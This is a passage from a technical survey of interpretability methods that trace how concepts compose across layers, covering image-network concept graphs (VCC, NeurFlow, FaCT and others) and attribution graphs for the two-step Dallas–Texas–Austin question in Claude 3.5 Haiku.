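| Both | 1 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| One | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each case the two units get equal weights, so a chart of their shares would show 50 percent each. But switching off one unit changes nothing under the first rule and eliminates the concept under the second. The errors of the fit would show that something is wrong, so it matters that Wang and colleagues don't report them.

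Averaging over the image discards positions as well. InceptionV1's car unit responds to windows above wheels, but CHAIN would record only the window unit's net effect in a given image. CHAIN also estimates each link separately, so Liu and colleagues' warning about links between neighbouring layers applies. Strong links from orange to skin and from skin to torso don't establish that the colour affects the pasture score.

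### A hierarchy of kinds

In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) study a taxonomic hierarchy from WordNet, a database of word meanings. In this hierarchy, a husky is a dog and a dog is a mammal. For each concept, they find the regions of a layer's activation maps that matter most to it, then train a linear classifier to tell these regions from the rest. They score each unit by its Shapley value, the average change in the classifier's output when the unit joins a random group of other units.

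In a late layer of VGG-19, one unit contributed most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", although the training labels named only specific categories. The "mammal" classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.04 in an early layer to about 0.8 in the late layer. The bird classifier also responded to car wheels because the two concepts shared units, a mistake that has little to do with depth.

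HINT can find "husky" and "animal" in the same layer, so a more general concept doesn't need a later layer. But the method doesn't link one layer to another, and Wang, Lee and Qi say it works poorly for concepts below the level of the training categories. It can show that some units serve many mammal concepts, but not how the network builds any of those concepts from a snout and fur.

### Training concepts at several depths

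CHAIN assumes an order in a network that was not trained to have one. Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) train the order into the network in *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*. They adapt *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict named attributes and then use them to choose a class. These models usually predict all their attributes at one layer near the end.

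Vemuri and colleagues define a *formal concept* as a set of classes together with all the attributes those classes share. Dogs, cats and tigers share "animal" and "vertebrate", while cats and tigers also share "feline". Arranging these concepts from general to specific gives a *lattice* with many levels. To match levels to depths, they sort images into clusters by their activations at each block of the network and count the classes in an average cluster. If that number is about 12 at some block, they match the block to a level whose concepts cover about 12 classes. The match therefore depends partly on the network's activations, whereas CHAIN fixes it in advance.

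At each chosen block the network predicts attributes and then scores the classes. It multiplies these scores by a filter from the previous chosen block:

$$\hat{s}_j = s_j \cdot \sigma(s_{j-1})$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. If the earlier block's value for fish is 0.01, nearly ruling it out, a later fish score of 8 shrinks to 0.08.

On ImageNet100, a set of 100 object classes, this model classified 91.9 percent of images correctly, compared with 88.3 percent for a standard concept bottleneck model. Depth made some difference, since moving the general attributes one block earlier lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points. When the network dropped the right class at an early stage, correcting attributes there also fixed more errors than correcting them at the last stage.

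Vemuri and colleagues also ran a removal test, which CHAIN lacks. Switching off a random 1 percent of the attributes cut accuracy on ImageNet100 from 91.9 to 60.6 percent, so the network evidently relies on them. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 points on a set of 50 animals, but that set has just 85 attributes, so 1 percent is only about one attribute.

These results come from networks trained to have a concept hierarchy, so they can't confirm that an ordinary classifier has one. If anything, they suggest it doesn't, because images of different classes stayed mixed until the last block in the standard bottleneck model but separated gradually in the new one. The main experiments also used only two of the lattices' 10 to 26 levels.

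Even in the new model, each block's attributes come from the network's ordinary activations at that depth, not from earlier attributes. Only the class scores connect the two levels directly. An analyst can therefore see that the network ruled out fish before classifying the image as a white stork, but not how it detected the stork's long orange beak.

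## Graphs of discovered concepts: the Visual Concept Connectome and its successors

CHAIN can find only the concepts on its list, and only in the layers assigned to them. The Visual Concept Connectome (VCC) of Kowal and colleagues works without a list. It sorts a network's own activations into concepts at each layer, then estimates how each concept affects those in later layers. Newer methods build similar graphs from other parts, and some test the links more directly.

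### From photographs to a graph

VCC starts with 50 photographs of one class and a choice of layers. It builds the graph in three steps:

1. It cuts up the photographs, starting at the last chosen layer. There it groups neighbouring positions with similar activations, which might separate a truck from the road. At the layer before, it divides each of these regions again, and so on back to the first chosen layer.
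2. It blacks out everything except one region, enlarges the region and runs it through the network again, so that the surroundings can't influence the result. At each layer it sorts the regions into 25 clusters by their average activations and discards clusters with too few images. The centre of each remaining cluster is a concept.
3. It gives each link between an earlier and a later concept a weight between 0 and 1.

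ACE, an older method, divides images by colour in the same way for every layer. Its regions covered about 2 percent of the image at each of four depths in ResNet-50, while VCC's grew with depth from 4 percent to 48 percent. Units in later layers respond to larger areas, so VCC's regions fit them better.

To weigh a link, VCC trains a concept activation vector $v$ that points from random images towards the earlier concept. Let $z$ be the activations of a region $x$ at the earlier layer, $g$ the part of the network between the two layers, and $q$ the centre of the later concept. The sensitivity is

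$$S(x) = -\nabla_z \lVert g(z) - q \rVert_2 \cdot v$$

It is positive if a small step towards the earlier concept brings the region closer to the later one. (The published formula has no minus sign, but the explanation beside it requires one.) If $M_q$ is the set of regions in the later concept's cluster, the weight of the link is the share of them with a positive sensitivity:

$$e = \frac{|\{x \in M_q : S(x) > 0\}|}{|M_q|}$$

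Kowal and colleagues repeat the calculation with 20 sets of random images and drop any link whose weight does not differ reliably from 0.5.

For example, suppose each layer has two units, the direction for "wheel" is (1, 0), and the later layer computes $g(z) = (2z_1,\; z_1 + z_2)$. The later concept, "wheel on the road", contains three regions whose average at the later layer is (4, 3).

| Region | Earlier layer | Later layer | Distance from (4, 3) | Distance after a step of 0.1 towards "wheel" |
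|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 2.24 | 2.01 |
| B | (1, 2) | (2, 3) | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| C | (4, 0) | (8, 4) | 4.12 | 4.34 |

Two of the three regions move closer, so the weight is 2/3 (about 0.67). Region C has the strongest wheel activation but counts against the link because it already lies beyond the centre. The weight therefore measures whether more "wheel" would make a region more typical of the later concept, not how much the wheel activation helped to produce that concept.

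Since the centre is the average of its regions, a step in almost any direction will bring some regions closer to it and take others further away. This may be why the average weights from the first three chosen layers of ResNet-50 were all close to 0.5, at 0.41, 0.55 and 0.48. Links from the last layer to the class averaged 0.92, but VCC weights these with the ordinary TCAV score, which doesn't use a centre. Kowal and colleagues report that links are stronger near the end of a network and attribute this to features being more class-specific there. The different measure could account for part of the increase.

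The weight also ignores the size of each effect. A tiny push towards the later concept in every region gives a weight of 1, while a large push in half the regions and a tiny pull away in the rest gives 0.5. A weight near 0 means the earlier concept pushes nearly every region away from the later one, but the graph shows it as a faint line, which makes the two concepts look barely connected.

### Testing the concepts and the links

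Kowal and colleagues tested the concepts by suppressing them in 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. At each of four layers they picked one concept at random and subtracted some of its direction from the activations:

$$z' = z - \epsilon\, \frac{q}{\lVert q \rVert}$$

As they increased $\epsilon$, accuracy on the class fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. This held for both convolutional networks and transformers, so the clusters evidently capture something the networks use. But a random direction is a weak baseline, because it usually has little to do with the activations that images of the class produce. The test also provides no evidence about the links.

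To check the links, Kowal and colleagues averaged the weights along each path from a concept to the class, and then averaged over all the paths. Concepts with a higher average also tended to produce higher total scores for the class when the researchers ran only those concepts' regions through the network. This supports the links, but only indirectly. The total is a sum over regions, so it also depends on how many regions a concept has. A path with weights of 1 and 0 also gets the same average as one with two weights of 0.5, although its second link shows no push towards the next concept. The researchers did not block a link to see whether the later concept weakened.

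### How many concepts a class needs

In the graph of VGG-16 for tow trucks, "wheel on the road" draws on wheels and asphalt in the layer before. In the graph for churches, a roof and the sky combine into a roof against the sky. Both look like concepts built from parts, though the researchers chose the names by interpreting the image regions.

Kowal and colleagues also built graphs for ten classes, using nearly every layer of three networks. The number of concepts peaked at about 20, between 30 and 40 percent of the way through the network, and fell to about two in the last layer, typically the object and its background. The branching factor, or the number of concepts each one connects to, ranged from 5 to 15 before also falling to about two.

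The settings partly determine these numbers. VCC starts with 25 clusters at each layer, so it could not have found many more than 20 concepts. Kowal and colleagues say that another way of choosing the number of regions could produce a different graph, although they found the regions meaningful in practice. Each graph also covers only one class, so the two concepts in the last layer are just the ones VCC found for tow trucks.

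Four-layer graphs, averaged over 50 classes, differed between architectures. In convolutional networks the branching factor fell from layer to layer, while in transformers it stayed steady until the last layer. The transformers' final links also varied more in weight. For tow trucks, over half the concepts in the last two layers of ResNet-50 showed mainly background, compared with only one concept in MViT, a transformer. Kowal and colleagues suggest that weighting concepts less evenly may help explain why transformers classify better, but they did not test this.

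A graph of four layers takes about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while a graph of all layers takes about 36 hours.

### A tricycle mistaken for a rickshaw

ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a tricycle with a folding hood as a rickshaw. To find out where the model went wrong, Kowal and colleagues built one graph from photographs of tricycles and another from photographs of rickshaws. They then divided the misclassified photograph into regions and matched each region to the nearest concept in either graph. The wheels and handlebars matched tricycle concepts, but from the second of the four layers onwards, the hood, the background and most regions overall matched rickshaw concepts.

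An explanation based on the last layer could have listed the hood and the background as evidence for "rickshaw". The graph also shows that the hood resembled a rickshaw's well before the last layer, and that the network did not confuse the wheels. Adjusting only the final classification step might therefore not be enough to prevent the mistake. This supports the modest claim, because accurate labels for the last layer would not show where the confusion began.

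It is less clear that the hood caused the mistake. Kowal and colleagues say only that it may have, and they did not suppress the hood concept to see whether the answer would change to "tricycle". Every region also has a nearest concept, even if the match is poor. If few of the 50 tricycles had hoods, the tricycle graph may have had no hood concept to match.

### Other nodes and other links

A concept in VCC is a direction in activation space, so the graph doesn't show which units produce it. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds its graph from groups of units, while *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) uses single units. According to *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), methods like VCC only approximate a concept's importance, so it introduces a network in which concepts are part of the computation. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*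 (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) is designed to follow individual images instead of summarising a class. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) looks for links that hold for all images, and reads them from the weights of a trained substitute for part of the network.

| Method | Node | Link |
|---|---|---|
| VCC | Cluster of image regions from one class | Share of regions that move towards the later concept |
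| NeurFlow | Group of units | Integrated Gradients from one unit to the next, added up over the groups |
| Granular Concept Circuits | Single unit | Effect of switching off the earlier unit, if both units respond to similar images |
| FaCT | Feature of a sparse autoencoder inside the network | Exact share of the later activation |
| Interlayer Concept Graph (Kim, Han and Kwak) | Concept direction, with the pixels that drive it | Integrated Gradients |
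| Concept circuits (Chen and colleagues) | Feature of a transcoder | Learned weight times how often both features are active |

### Groups of units that define a later unit

NeurFlow links a unit's label directly to units in the preceding layer. It describes a unit by the 50 image patches that activate it most, then searches for the few earlier units whose removal would change that set the most. If only 20 of the 50 patches remain after a removal, the removed units evidently affect what the later unit detects. Testing every combination would take too long, so Cao and colleagues rank the earlier units by Integrated Gradients and keep the top 16.

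To check the shortcut, they removed random sets of earlier units and compared each set's score with the resulting change in the patches. For single units, the correlation was above 0.6 in every layer they tested and nearly perfect in several layers of ResNet-50, but it was weaker for larger sets. This is a better test of a link than VCC's because they changed the earlier unit and looked at the later one.

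They also masked the chosen units in 50 classes. In one late layer of GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), this reduced accuracy almost to zero, while masking the same number of random units had little effect.

A unit may respond to several unrelated things, so NeurFlow sorts the unit's patches into sets with a common theme and gives each set its own links. Each link's weight is its share of the total absolute effect and can be negative. If two earlier units have scores of 3 and −1, their weights are 0.75 and −0.25. The negative weight records inhibition, which VCC would show as a faint line.

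Cao and colleagues used such a graph to examine why ResNet-50 classified some pictures without bees as bees. In a late layer they found groups of units for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. Most of the misclassified pictures scored high for petals and green backgrounds. When the researchers masked the units in those groups, the network no longer classified the pictures as bees, whereas masking random units hardly changed its output. They also checked the groups' names and found that the pictures whose bee score fell most after masking a group contained the feature it was named for. The explanation of the false bees is therefore better supported than that of the rickshaw.

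They also had GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, name the groups for the class "great white shark" and explain how one layer's groups turn into the next layer's. But GPT-4o guesses at these relations by comparing how the pictures in each group look, while the evidence for them is the weight of the links between groups.

### A chain of units that keep the same concept

Granular Concept Circuits run forwards from units that respond unusually strongly to one photograph. Kwon and colleagues switch off such a unit and measure how much the activation of each unit in the next layer falls. Each unit's score is its share of the total fall, so falls of 6, 3 and 1 give scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Two units are linked only if the score is exceptionally high and the sets of images that most activate them overlap more than average. Repeating this from layer to layer gives a separate circuit for each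 starting unit. A photograph of a scoreboard produced 17 circuits, including one for flags, one for a clock and one for the sky.

ResNet-50's average score on 100 random photographs was 17.17. It fell to 6.41 when Kwon and colleagues switched off the units in the circuits, but only to 16.12 when they switched off the same number of units outside the circuits. Removing the strongest links in the network's last block also lowered performance, which is some evidence for the links themselves.

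However, requiring similar images makes the method better at following a concept than at finding what the network builds it from. For example, one published circuit goes from blue tones to blue scales and then to blue patterns on decorative objects. The wheel unit that feeds InceptionV1's car detector might respond most to bicycles, and the method could then reject the link as spurious. It also sets negative effects to zero, so it would miss that wheels inhibit the car unit when they are at the top.

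Of 33 people surveyed, 70 percent thought that these circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than VCC did. Such preferences are a poor guide to faithfulness, as the ratings of Interpretable Basis Decomposition showed.

### Contributions that add up exactly

Most of these methods explain a network after training. FaCT instead changes the network so that its explanations are exact. It uses *B-cos* layers, in which the effective weights depend on how well a unit's weights match its input. If $w$ is a unit's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and $x$ its input, the output is

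$$y = (w \cdot x)\,|\cos(w, x)|^{B-1}$$

For any given input the cosine is a number, so the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The same is true of a stack of such layers. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues place a sparse autoencoder between two layers and pass on only the activations it rebuilds from its features. Each class score is then exactly the sum of the features' contributions. With autoencoders at two depths, the activation of a later feature is likewise the sum of the earlier features' contributions. In their example of a school bus, an early "curve" feature contributes 2.9 percent of a later "wheel" feature's activation.

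As with the contributions of paths, an exact sum doesn't predict what happens when a part is removed. Take $B = 2$, $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (4, 3)$. The cosine is 0.96 and the output is 4.61, of which each input contributes 2.30. Without the first input, the cosine falls to 0.8 and the output to 1.92. The loss is 2.69, more than the first input's contribution, because removing it also lowered the weight on the second. So the contribution of "curve" is exact for one run of the network, but removing "curve" could lower "wheel" by more or less than 2.9 percent.

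Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested the contributions by deleting features from most to least important and recording how fast the score fell. The score fell faster with their ranking than with rankings based on two common measures of importance. In early layers, though, accuracy collapsed after a few deletions. The features responsible were active on every image and probably represented the average activation, which the autoencoder always needs. A steep fall can therefore come from deleting something that does not belong in an explanation of any particular class. When they protected these features from deletion, the collapse disappeared and their ranking still did best.

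FaCT also avoids a weakness of the rickshaw example, because all its classes share one set of features. When the network mistook basketball for volleyball, features for a ball, jerseys and limbs contributed to both scores. VCC would have found separate concepts for each class and could not have shown that they were the same. FaCT's accuracy on ImageNet was within 3 percentage points of that of a B-cos network without the autoencoder. But its explanations apply only to networks of this kind, so they don't show how an ordinary ResNet-50 recognises a wheel.

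### When the active position is not the evidence

Researchers usually name a feature in an image network by looking at where it is active. Kim, Han and Kwak show that this can fail in transformers, where attention moves information between positions. One transformer feature seemed to stand for despair. In a picture of spilled pills, it was most active on an irrelevant patch of background, although the pills caused the activation. Another feature was active at seemingly arbitrary places but evidently responds to "three", since the pixels that activated it showed three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third.

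To find these pixels, the researchers traced a feature's activation back through the earlier layers. They tested the result by adding patches of the image to a blank canvas, starting with those ranked most important, and measuring how quickly the activation returned. In most layers, it returned faster when they ranked patches by this tracing than when they ranked them by where the feature was active.

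These cases give limited support to the strong claim. A label based on the active patch would lead to false predictions about what the feature detects, because earlier layers have moved the information. A single attention layer could cause the same mistake, but more layers mix the positions further, and the problem is worst in late layers.

The Interlayer Concept Graph shows which pixels drive each concept. Kim, Han and Kwak compared several formulas for the links in an insertion and deletion test between pairs of layers, and Integrated Gradients was the most faithful. Unlike the link weights in VCC, Integrated Gradients measures the size of an effect as well as its direction.

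### Links that hold for every image

All the links so far depend on particular images. Chen, Li and Peng instead train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a substitute for a transformer's MLP layers that does their computation with a larger set of sparse features. Its weights are the same for every image, so they can serve as general links between features. But many features with large weights between them are almost never active together, so Chen, Li and Peng multiply each weight by the share of cases in which both features are active. A weight of 0.8 between features that are active together in 1 percent of cases becomes 0.008, which is less than the 0.06 produced by a weight of 0.2 and a share of 30 percent.

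To test the links, they took the ten earlier features with the strongest links for a class and replaced them with their average values. These are the mean accuracies over 50 ImageNet classes for three transformers, which differ mainly in how they were trained:

| Features replaced | CLIP | DINO | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten at random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by weight alone | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
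| Top ten by joint activity alone | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by both | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Combining the two measures worked best in every network, so the links reflect more than feature co-occurrence. The advantage was much smaller for DINO. Replacing random features raised CLIP's accuracy by 6 points, which suggests that differences of that size mean little.

Chen and colleagues also extract a smaller circuit for a class by combining its images, and measure the circuit's faithfulness:

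$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the class score, $G$ the full set of features, $C$ the circuit with every other feature set to its average, and $\varnothing$ the case where all features are set to their averages. If the scores are 20 for $G$, 14 for $C$ and 5 for $\varnothing$, the faithfulness is 9/15, or 0.6. The same formula applied to everything outside the circuit should give a low value, because a high one would mean the network could produce the class score without the circuit. On CLIP, the transcoder's circuits did better on both measures than circuits from sparse autoencoders, by 24.4 and 22.1 percent.

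This measure depends only on which features are in the circuit, so two circuits with the same features but different links would get the same score. It can show that a graph contains the right concepts, but testing whether "wheel" feeds "school bus" requires a method like NeurFlow's, which removes an earlier part and examines the later one.

The circuits still helped correct a network. Chen and colleagues studied a classifier that had learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds partly by the background and recognised only 48 percent of waterbirds photographed on land. They extracted one circuit from pictures with water and one from pictures with land, and assumed that features in both circuits related to the birds and features in only one related to the background. Averaging out the background features raised accuracy on waterbirds on land to 71 percent, while accuracy on landbirds on land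 fell from 98 to 95 percent. Averaging out the same number of randomly chosen, highly active features lowered accuracy on the waterbirds to 22 percent.

A transcoder reproduces the MLP layers and reflects attention only indirectly, which is a serious omission in a transformer. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that people still have to interpret the features, and that the general links do not fully capture cause and effect.

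## A two-step question in a language model: the state capital example

To complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, gives "Austin" a probability of 98 percent. The model may take the same two steps, or it may have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Correct labels for its "Dallas" and "Austin" features would fit either explanation.

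The Space Needle example involved a single fact. If Haiku answers the Dallas question in two steps, a later part of the network has to use the result of an earlier one, so the question directly tests composition across depth. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) looked for the intermediate step using a method described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025).

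### A substitute for the model's neurons

A sparse autoencoder can separate concepts stored in superposition, but each of its features usually combines many neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that each neuron applies a nonlinear function, which makes it hard to trace how one feature affects the next. They proposed replacing the MLP layer with a transcoder, so that the nonlinear step happens inside the features.

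Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, the kind of substitute that Chen and colleagues later trained for image models. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer but can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

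$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training brings $\hat y^\ell$ close to the real MLP output while penalising active features. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7 percent.

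The substitute is far from perfect. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers in an 18-layer test model with their largest transcoder, and the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 percent of prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure.

To study a single prompt, they add an *error term* at each layer and token, equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's output. They also keep the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream fixed at their values from the original run. The resulting *local replacement model* produces exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. But the match holds by construction, so it is no evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

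### What an edge means

An *attribution graph* describes the local replacement model's computation on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* distinguishes four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes from $s$ to $t$ that do not pass through another feature. Some of these routes stay in the residual stream of one token, while others run through attention heads. Since the attention patterns are fixed, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold.

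Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, and a "state" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.25. Their edges to the "Texas" feature are 2 and 0.5. If an error term adds 0.3, the total input is 2.8, and the "Texas" feature is active if its threshold is below 2.8. The error term supplies about a tenth of the input, but it has no interpretation and no incoming edges, so anyone tracing the computation backwards has to stop there.

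Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove about nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20 percent. They then group features by hand into *supernodes*. For example, several features respond to Texas in different contexts, and in the Dallas prompt they all seem to stand for the state. The label "Texas" therefore applies to a group of features that people assembled for this prompt, partly based on the features' connections.

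### Through Texas, and around it

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, with some help from "state". Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which makes the model name a capital city. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups together raise the score for "Austin", partly through a further group that Lindsey and colleagues call "say Austin". Besides this two-step route, the graph contains a shortcut, an edge from "Dallas" straight to "say Austin".

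Lindsey and colleagues tested this in Haiku itself by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their usual activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but barely changed "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", the model no longer named a capital.

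The researchers also replaced the "Texas" features with features for other places, which they found by running similar prompts. For the first row of this table, they asked about the state containing Oakland, took the "California" features from that run and activated them in the Dallas prompt. The strengths and probabilities come from the diagrams in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

| Features inserted | City in the other prompt | Strength | New answer | Probability |
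|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain these answers. Later layers evidently combine whichever place they receive with the request for a capital. This is much better evidence of composition than the order in which probes can detect concepts, because the researchers changed the intermediate concept and the final answer changed to match.

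The experiment does not show how much each route matters in an ordinary run. The inserted features were set to two or eight times their activity in the prompts they came from, and the "Texas" features to minus twice their normal value. Changes this large may have overwhelmed a shortcut that normally contributes a good deal. Lindsey and colleagues also note that the places needing the higher strength were not US states, so they may fit less naturally into the circuit.

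The balance between the routes matters when someone edits the model. Suppose Texas moved its capital to Houston and someone changed the model's link from Texas to Austin to match. The two-step route would then lead from Dallas to Houston, but the shortcut would still lead to Austin. The labels "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin" would be correct whichever route was stronger, so they would not help to predict the answer, as the modest claim implies.

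### How often the graphs are informative

Lindsey and colleagues estimate, without a formal test, that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the published examples are the successes, and that even these reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason for the failures is that the graphs take attention patterns as given. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this omission made the graph essentially useless. Error terms can be just as damaging. When they gave Haiku a request for malware in garbled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so they couldn't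 trace why it refused.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the edges predict the effects of interventions. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. They suspect that holding the rescaling step fixed distorts the size of the effects. The same step hides part of a missing head's effect in self-repair. The graphs are therefore least reliable for long chains, which matter most for explaining how a network builds its answer across depth.

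According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have collaborated to replicate and extend the work on attribution graphs.

### A sum that no single step can produce

Arithmetic makes the role of depth clearer because researchers can check a feature on every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues found that, for 36 + 59, Haiku estimates the size of the sum and works out its last digit along separate routes. On the last-digit route, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a look-up feature for that pair of digits, which then activates features for sums that end in 5.

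The intermediate step is necessary. A feature's input before its threshold is a sum of separate effects, say $u(x)$ from the first number and $v(y)$ from the second. It follows that

$$[u(1)+v(4)] + [u(2)+v(3)] = [u(1)+v(3)] + [u(2)+v(4)]$$

If a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the two terms on the left each exceed its threshold. At least one term on the right must exceed it too, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A feature that responds to all sums of 5 and to nothing else therefore cannot get its input directly from the two numbers. It needs earlier features that combine them.

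Ameisen and colleagues say they made many mistakes when they labelled these features from examples of text alone. For example, they labelled the look-up feature for 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5, because a 5 followed in the examples. Someone who relied on that label would expect the feature to respond to 7 + 8 as well. The label is wrong because it describes the result that later layers compute from the feature, which is itself an intermediate step. This supports the strong claim in one narrow case, although the label is for a transcoder feature, not one of the network's own units.

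### Features that skip a step

A cross-layer transcoder can also hide intermediate steps. A feature at layer 1 may add directly to the output at layer 10, even where the original model first computes an intermediate result at layer 5.

*Circuit Tracing* gives an example with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which a model should complete with "Denmark". With a separate transcoder for each layer, Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path of "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these steps to features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, and one missing feature no longer breaks the chain. But the separate transcoders also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other, and the cross-layer graph did not. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model also does this, the cross-layer graph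 misrepresents it. In one comparison, the path from the prompt to the answer averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that training encourages such shortcuts. The penalty on a feature depends on the length of all its output vectors concatenated into one. If a feature adds a vector of length 1 at each of two layers, the concatenated vector has a length of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Two separate features with one such vector each have a total length of 2. The penalty is therefore smaller when a single early feature produces both results than when a second feature computes the later result from the earlier one.

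The researchers demonstrated this in a tiny network with hand-set weights and four true-or-false inputs. The first layer computes whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true, and whether exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. The second layer computes whether both conditions hold. A cross-layer transcoder matched the network's behaviour on every input without using any features in the second layer. Its first-layer features acted as a look-up table, with one feature for each of the four input combinations that lead to "yes". The transcoder therefore represented a two-step computation as a single step.

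A look-up table can easily cover a network with only 16 possible inputs, but a language model would need a far larger one. The researchers do report what they call preliminary evidence that the two kinds of transcoder sometimes produce very different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models. Nobody knows the true circuit in those cases, so the separate transcoders could be the ones that are wrong.

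In the Dallas example, this objection casts more doubt on the shortcut than on the step through Texas. A transcoder that tends to skip steps would not be expected to add a false one, and the swaps confirmed that "Texas" matters in the original model. But the direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" is what a skipped step would look like. It may reflect a memorised association in Haiku or intermediate features that the transcoder left out. The swaps cannot show which, because they changed only the "Texas" features.

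### The same example with ordinary neurons

Researchers built cross-layer transcoders because they assumed that a model's own neurons were too tangled for tracing circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) disputes this assumption, and its results are the best defence of single units.

They began with subject-verb agreement in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should give "like" a higher logit than "likes". They scored every neuron by its effect on the difference between the two logits, kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit and set all the others to their average activation. They measured faithfulness with the same formula as Chen and colleagues. The value should be near 1 for the circuit and near 0 for the remaining neurons.

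About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons came close to perfect on both tests, averaged over four types of sentence. The circuits were about as small as those made from sparse autoencoder features, and they had no error terms because the neurons are part of the model. However, they contained only MLP neurons, so they do not explain how attention carries information from "managers" to the verb's position.

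Two choices made the circuits this small. One was to use neuron activations instead of the outputs of MLP layers. An MLP layer first computes an activation for each neuron, then multiplies the activations by a matrix called the *down-projection* to get the vector it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had treated the entries of this output vector as the units. Arora and colleagues found that, with the same scoring method, circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller.

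A small example shows how the difference can arise. Suppose three neurons have activations of 3, 0 and 0, and the down-projection gives the first neuron weights of 0.4, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The output vector is (1.2, −0.9, 0.6, 1.5). The one active neuron has changed all four output entries, so a circuit of outputs would need four units to capture its effect. In Llama, a single neuron can change thousands of entries.

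Arora and colleagues hypothesize a deeper reason. The network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which may lead concepts to line up with individual neurons during training. No such function acts on the separate entries of the output vector, so there is no particular reason for concepts to line up with those entries. This explanation fits the finding that AlexNet's rotated units matched far fewer concepts.

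The other choice was the scoring method. With Integrated Gradients, which needs many passes through the network, circuits were still somewhat larger for neurons than for autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues closed the gap with RelP, which treats the network as linear around a given input and needs only one backward pass. They used this linear approximation only to choose the neurons and tested faithfulness on the original model.

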